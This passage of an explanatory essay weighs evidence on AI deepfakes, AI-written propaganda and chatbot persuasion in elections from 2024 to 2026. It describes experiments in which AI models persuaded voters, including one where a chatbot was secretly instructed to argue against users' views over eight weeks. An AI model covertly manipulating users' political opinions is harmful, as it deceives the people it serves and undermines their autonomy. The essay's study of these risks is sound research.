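Jain did not name deepfakes as a cause of the riots. He mentioned AI mainly as a possible way to help fact-checkers find the most harmful claims sooner. This is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind since 2023, because the committee asked him about the riots and content moderation, not about synthetic media or elections.

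On moderation, Jain conceded that many fact-checks had been repetitive or about frivolous topics. He proposed that professionals handle the riskiest claims and users write notes on the rest, and that a British law require platforms to do something similar. He disclosed that Logically itself did such work for platforms.

Jain proposed replacing Meta's concept of coordinated inauthentic behaviour with "co-ordinated adversarial behaviour", which would cover bots and real people who coordinate maliciously against a country, a community or an individual. Regulators would look at how accounts behaved and ignore their opinions, so the same rule would apply to people promoting diversity programmes and people opposing them. Jain thought this might give Britain some common ground with the United States, where politicians were attacking European speech laws.

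The change would close a gap, because Meta's term can miss people who organise harassment under their own names. But malice is harder to establish than a false identity. A thousand residents who agree to send a minister complaints on the same morning may produce the same pattern of posts as a thousand people trying to frighten her. Someone would usually have to read the messages to tell the two groups apart, so the rule would depend on content after all.

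## What did later studies find about AI's effect on the 2024 elections?

Researchers who studied the 2024 elections found AI-made disinformation in many countries, but not much of it, and no good evidence that it decided a national result. Most of them counted known cases, which is a better measure of how common fakes were than of how they affected voters. Experiments published since then have found that chatbots can substantially shift people's political views in conversations about politics.

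### How much AI content researchers found

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted just 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election campaign. Its researcher Sam Stockwell gave MPs this figure in May 2026, according to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In a separate survey by his colleagues, about 6% of voters recalled seeing a particular political deepfake.

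The committee's chair asked how many of that 6% had realised it was fake, and Stockwell had no figure. Someone who believes a deepfake won't remember it as one, so the survey misses the most successful fakes.

Simon and Altay collected similar counts from other places:

| Where | What people counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers had examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
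| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms | Misinformation that fact-checkers had identified | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its total of 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The last figure comes to about 23 fact-checks. Logically Facts' 11% for the British election was much higher, but it covered only one campaign and a wider range of technology. In all these counts, a fake that ten million people saw has the same weight as one that ten thousand saw.

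In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for an AI clone of it to read to voters. The 39 deceptive cases included four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses.

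Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example with a hired video editor or voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to have been made with a hired actor, not AI.

Their examples include the best-known American case, a recorded call that voters received before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an impressionist could have made the recording about as easily, and that its effect is unclear because listeners had to believe the president was calling them personally. The last point is slightly overstated, because American politicians often send out recorded calls and listeners only had to believe that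 Biden had recorded one.

The cost comparison is convincing for a single fake like this, but less so against Jain's argument that AI would let a campaign write thousands of versions of a message, since a few hundred dollars each would soon add up. The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, begun in September 2023, has 133 entries.

Pamposh Raina, who heads India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, writes in *Year of elections* that the unit reviewed hundreds of audio and video files and saw more videos with synthetic soundtracks than deepfakes. Often the pictures involved no generative AI. The unit, which helped Logically Facts check the Yadav video, ran a WhatsApp line to which anyone could send a suspicious recording. If at least three detection tools pointed to AI, the unit asked outside specialists to look.

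Raina calls many of these videos cheap fakes, even though their voices came from AI. Another researcher might count the same videos as AI content, so comparisons between countries are less reliable than they look. Detection tools also have trouble detecting synthetic speech, especially with music or background noise, so the unit may have missed some. Raina gives no exact numbers, and people sent in only what they already suspected.

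### The argument that people overestimated AI

Simon and Altay's July 2025 paper tries to explain why the counts were low and why more fakes might not have mattered much. They start from the premise that it is hard to persuade large numbers of people of anything. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

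A fake has no effect unless people see it, and AI lowers the cost of producing content but not of reaching voters. During a campaign, voters already get more messages than they can read. The people most open to false stories tend to look for them and have always found plenty. Improving the quality of fakes also adds little, because a viewer who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a new caption.

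Simon and Altay argue that older influences far outweigh any remaining effect of AI. Party loyalty often forms early in life, and voters also respond to their economic circumstances, the groups they belong to and what politicians tell them. Politicians can spread falsehoods without AI. Simon and Altay quote Ritu Kapur, an Indian media entrepreneur, who said, "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections".

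They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in 2024 but not subtler ones. The point about attention seems to me the hardest to answer, because it applies however good the fakes become. The evidence on persuasion is also strong, but it comes from adverts and conventional campaigning, which differ from a chatbot that answers each objection. An average effect near zero is also less reassuring when a few thousand votes will decide a race.

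One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would probably have been signs such as discrepancies in the polls. But a voter persuaded by a deepfake in September will tell pollsters her new preference in October, and the polls will match the result. AI would cause a discrepancy only by changing minds late or affecting who turned out.

### What the counts leave out

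Most researchers can't see private messages, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The Indian WhatsApp study partly fills it, and its low figure supports Simon and Altay's argument, but the study covers only messages that went viral.

AI-written text is a bigger gap. Stockwell told MPs about a Russian-linked article for British readers that accidentally still contained its makers' instructions to the chatbot, including that Russia was good and Ukraine bad. Without that mistake, readers would have had little evidence that AI wrote it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The outlets' editors apparently hadn't noticed. OpenAI could see the accounts that wrote the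 stories, but fact-checkers can't.

Few of the 2024 studies measured effects on votes. That would require comparing voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't, which researchers can't do afterwards from a list of viral videos. So the finding of "no evidence" of an effect on results partly reflects how little researchers could test.

Some harms would not appear in election results, even with perfect data. Stockwell described deepfake pornography of female MPs, and other deepfakes that drew violent comments against the politicians they showed. Such attacks could drive people out of politics without changing any votes. He also found voters in comment sections who no longer knew what to believe, even after someone had debunked a fake. Simon and Altay also worry that the focus on election results distracts from harassment.

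Renée DiResta, who studied online propaganda at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues in *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (2026) that generative AI is neither an apocalypse for Indian elections nor "just noise". She cites reports of more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls in two months of the 2024 campaign. Some AI content was ordinary outreach in a country where campaigns work in 22 languages, and some was manipulation, such as faked footage of an actor criticising the prime minister. She thinks the most important factor is how much people trust the institutions and media around them when they encounter a fake.

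An earlier episode fits her argument. In November 2023, Narendra Modi warned of deepfakes after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing a traditional dance. Waghre (2026) notes in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the video was real and showed a man who looks like him. No count of AI content would include the video, but it still left Modi unsure of what he was seeing.

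DiResta's figure of 50 million calls also shows that a list of viral fakes leaves out much of the political use of AI, but it isn't evidence that the calls deceived anyone or changed a vote. She and the sceptics have fairly similar views on trust. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon, but fears that careless use of it by governments, parties and news organisations will reduce public confidence in them.

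### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

The best evidence that Simon and Altay could have underestimated the risk AI poses to elections comes from experiments published after their paper. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

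In the American experiment on the 2024 election, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a bot that favoured her. Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. About a third of the change remained weeks later, according to PsyPost.

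These are points on a rating scale, not shares of the vote. A Trump supporter whose preference moves from 90 to 86 will still vote for Trump. But David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect in the US was much bigger than he would expect from a campaign advert. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the result would apply to a real campaign.

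In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. Both tried to change strangers' minds by text, mostly about British policy issues. The AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

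The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage counts against Simon and Altay's 2025 observation that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. But the study didn't test their point about attention, because the researchers recruited people to have the conversations.

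Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in everyday chatbot use, where nobody arranges the argument. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

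The secret campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters. The arguments it did make were also weak, usually a few sentences in a conversation about something else. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other people's. Participants also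 rated the secretly persuasive version as more biased than the ordinary one.

This is the best test so far of whether AI persuasion seen in the laboratory also occurs in ordinary life, and its results support the sceptics. But it covers only one method, in which a company quietly changes its own chatbot's instructions. A campaign could instead use bots that start political arguments by text message or pose as ordinary users on social media. Velez and colleagues also kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, so a company that pushed harder might be more persuasive, at a greater risk of getting caught.

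In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the newest models have become very good at persuasion, but thinks it may be harder to turn this into influence outside the laboratory.

### Romania and coordinated accounts

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first. Declassified intelligence documents alleged that a coordinated TikTok campaign had promoted him. The central allegation concerned coordinated accounts and hidden promotion, not deepfakes, although people sometimes cite this as the election that AI overturned.

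A network of linked accounts can promote a genuine speech as easily as a fake one, and one person without a network can make a deepfake. We can therefore learn little about AI content from the annulment, which also doesn't show how many votes the alleged campaign won.

Before the 2026 election in the Indian state of Assam, a forensic audit traced 273 coordinated accounts that had published 432 AI-generated posts, with 45.4 million views in total. The posts included 31 deepfakes of the opposition leader Gaurav Gogoi. These figures need some caution because they come from a newsletter, The Observation Post, which took them from the news site The Federal. The view count also doesn't show how many people saw the posts, and coordinated accounts can inflate each other's numbers. But if the audit is right, one state election had far more AI disinformation than researchers found in the whole British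 campaign of 2024.

### Elections since 2024

In Britain, Stockwell's evidence suggests that deceptive election deepfakes are still rare. During the 2026 local elections, the Electoral Commission tested a detection system on 900,000 posts and found ten worrying examples. Stockwell called such cases low in volume but high in risk. His main worry for the next three to five years was AI agents that watch social media, write messages, measure the response and adjust, much like the "influence GPT" that Jain described in 2023. He said this had not happened yet.

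Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent who gave evidence beside him, was more worried about steady exposure between elections. She described "decline porn", often AI-made videos that show British cities in a worse state than they are. She had traced some of them to creators in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives, and several viewers told her that such content had affected how they voted in the local elections. People can misjudge why they voted as they did, but their accounts are some evidence about votes, which the counts don't provide. Some commenters knew a video was AI and said they agreed with it anyway, so a label would not have helped much.

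American campaigns have taken up AI much faster. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, an early count for the 2026 midterm elections, found 33 political adverts that used AI, 48% of which disclosed it. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 by September, with just under $80 million spent on them. In October the project's count reached 220 adverts and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers its totals too low, because many states don't require labels.

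Some of these adverts show real candidates saying things they never said. PolitiFact reports that in Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six adverts mocking the Senate candidate James Talarico. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist."

Advertising money matters for Simon and Altay's argument about attention because a campaign can buy an audience, while someone who posts a deepfake anonymously has to attract one. Their evidence on persuasion still applies to AI adverts, since most adverts have very little effect.

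Voters have also begun to consult AI. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, though only 1% called it their most credible source. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

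Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuading people outside studies. He reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects very large effects, but a weaker one to anyone who expects small effects. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the secret campaign moved hypothetical votes by about one point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero even with a comparison group and more than 2,500 respondents. An election has no comparison group, so a shift of that size could decide a close race without anyone being able to show it.
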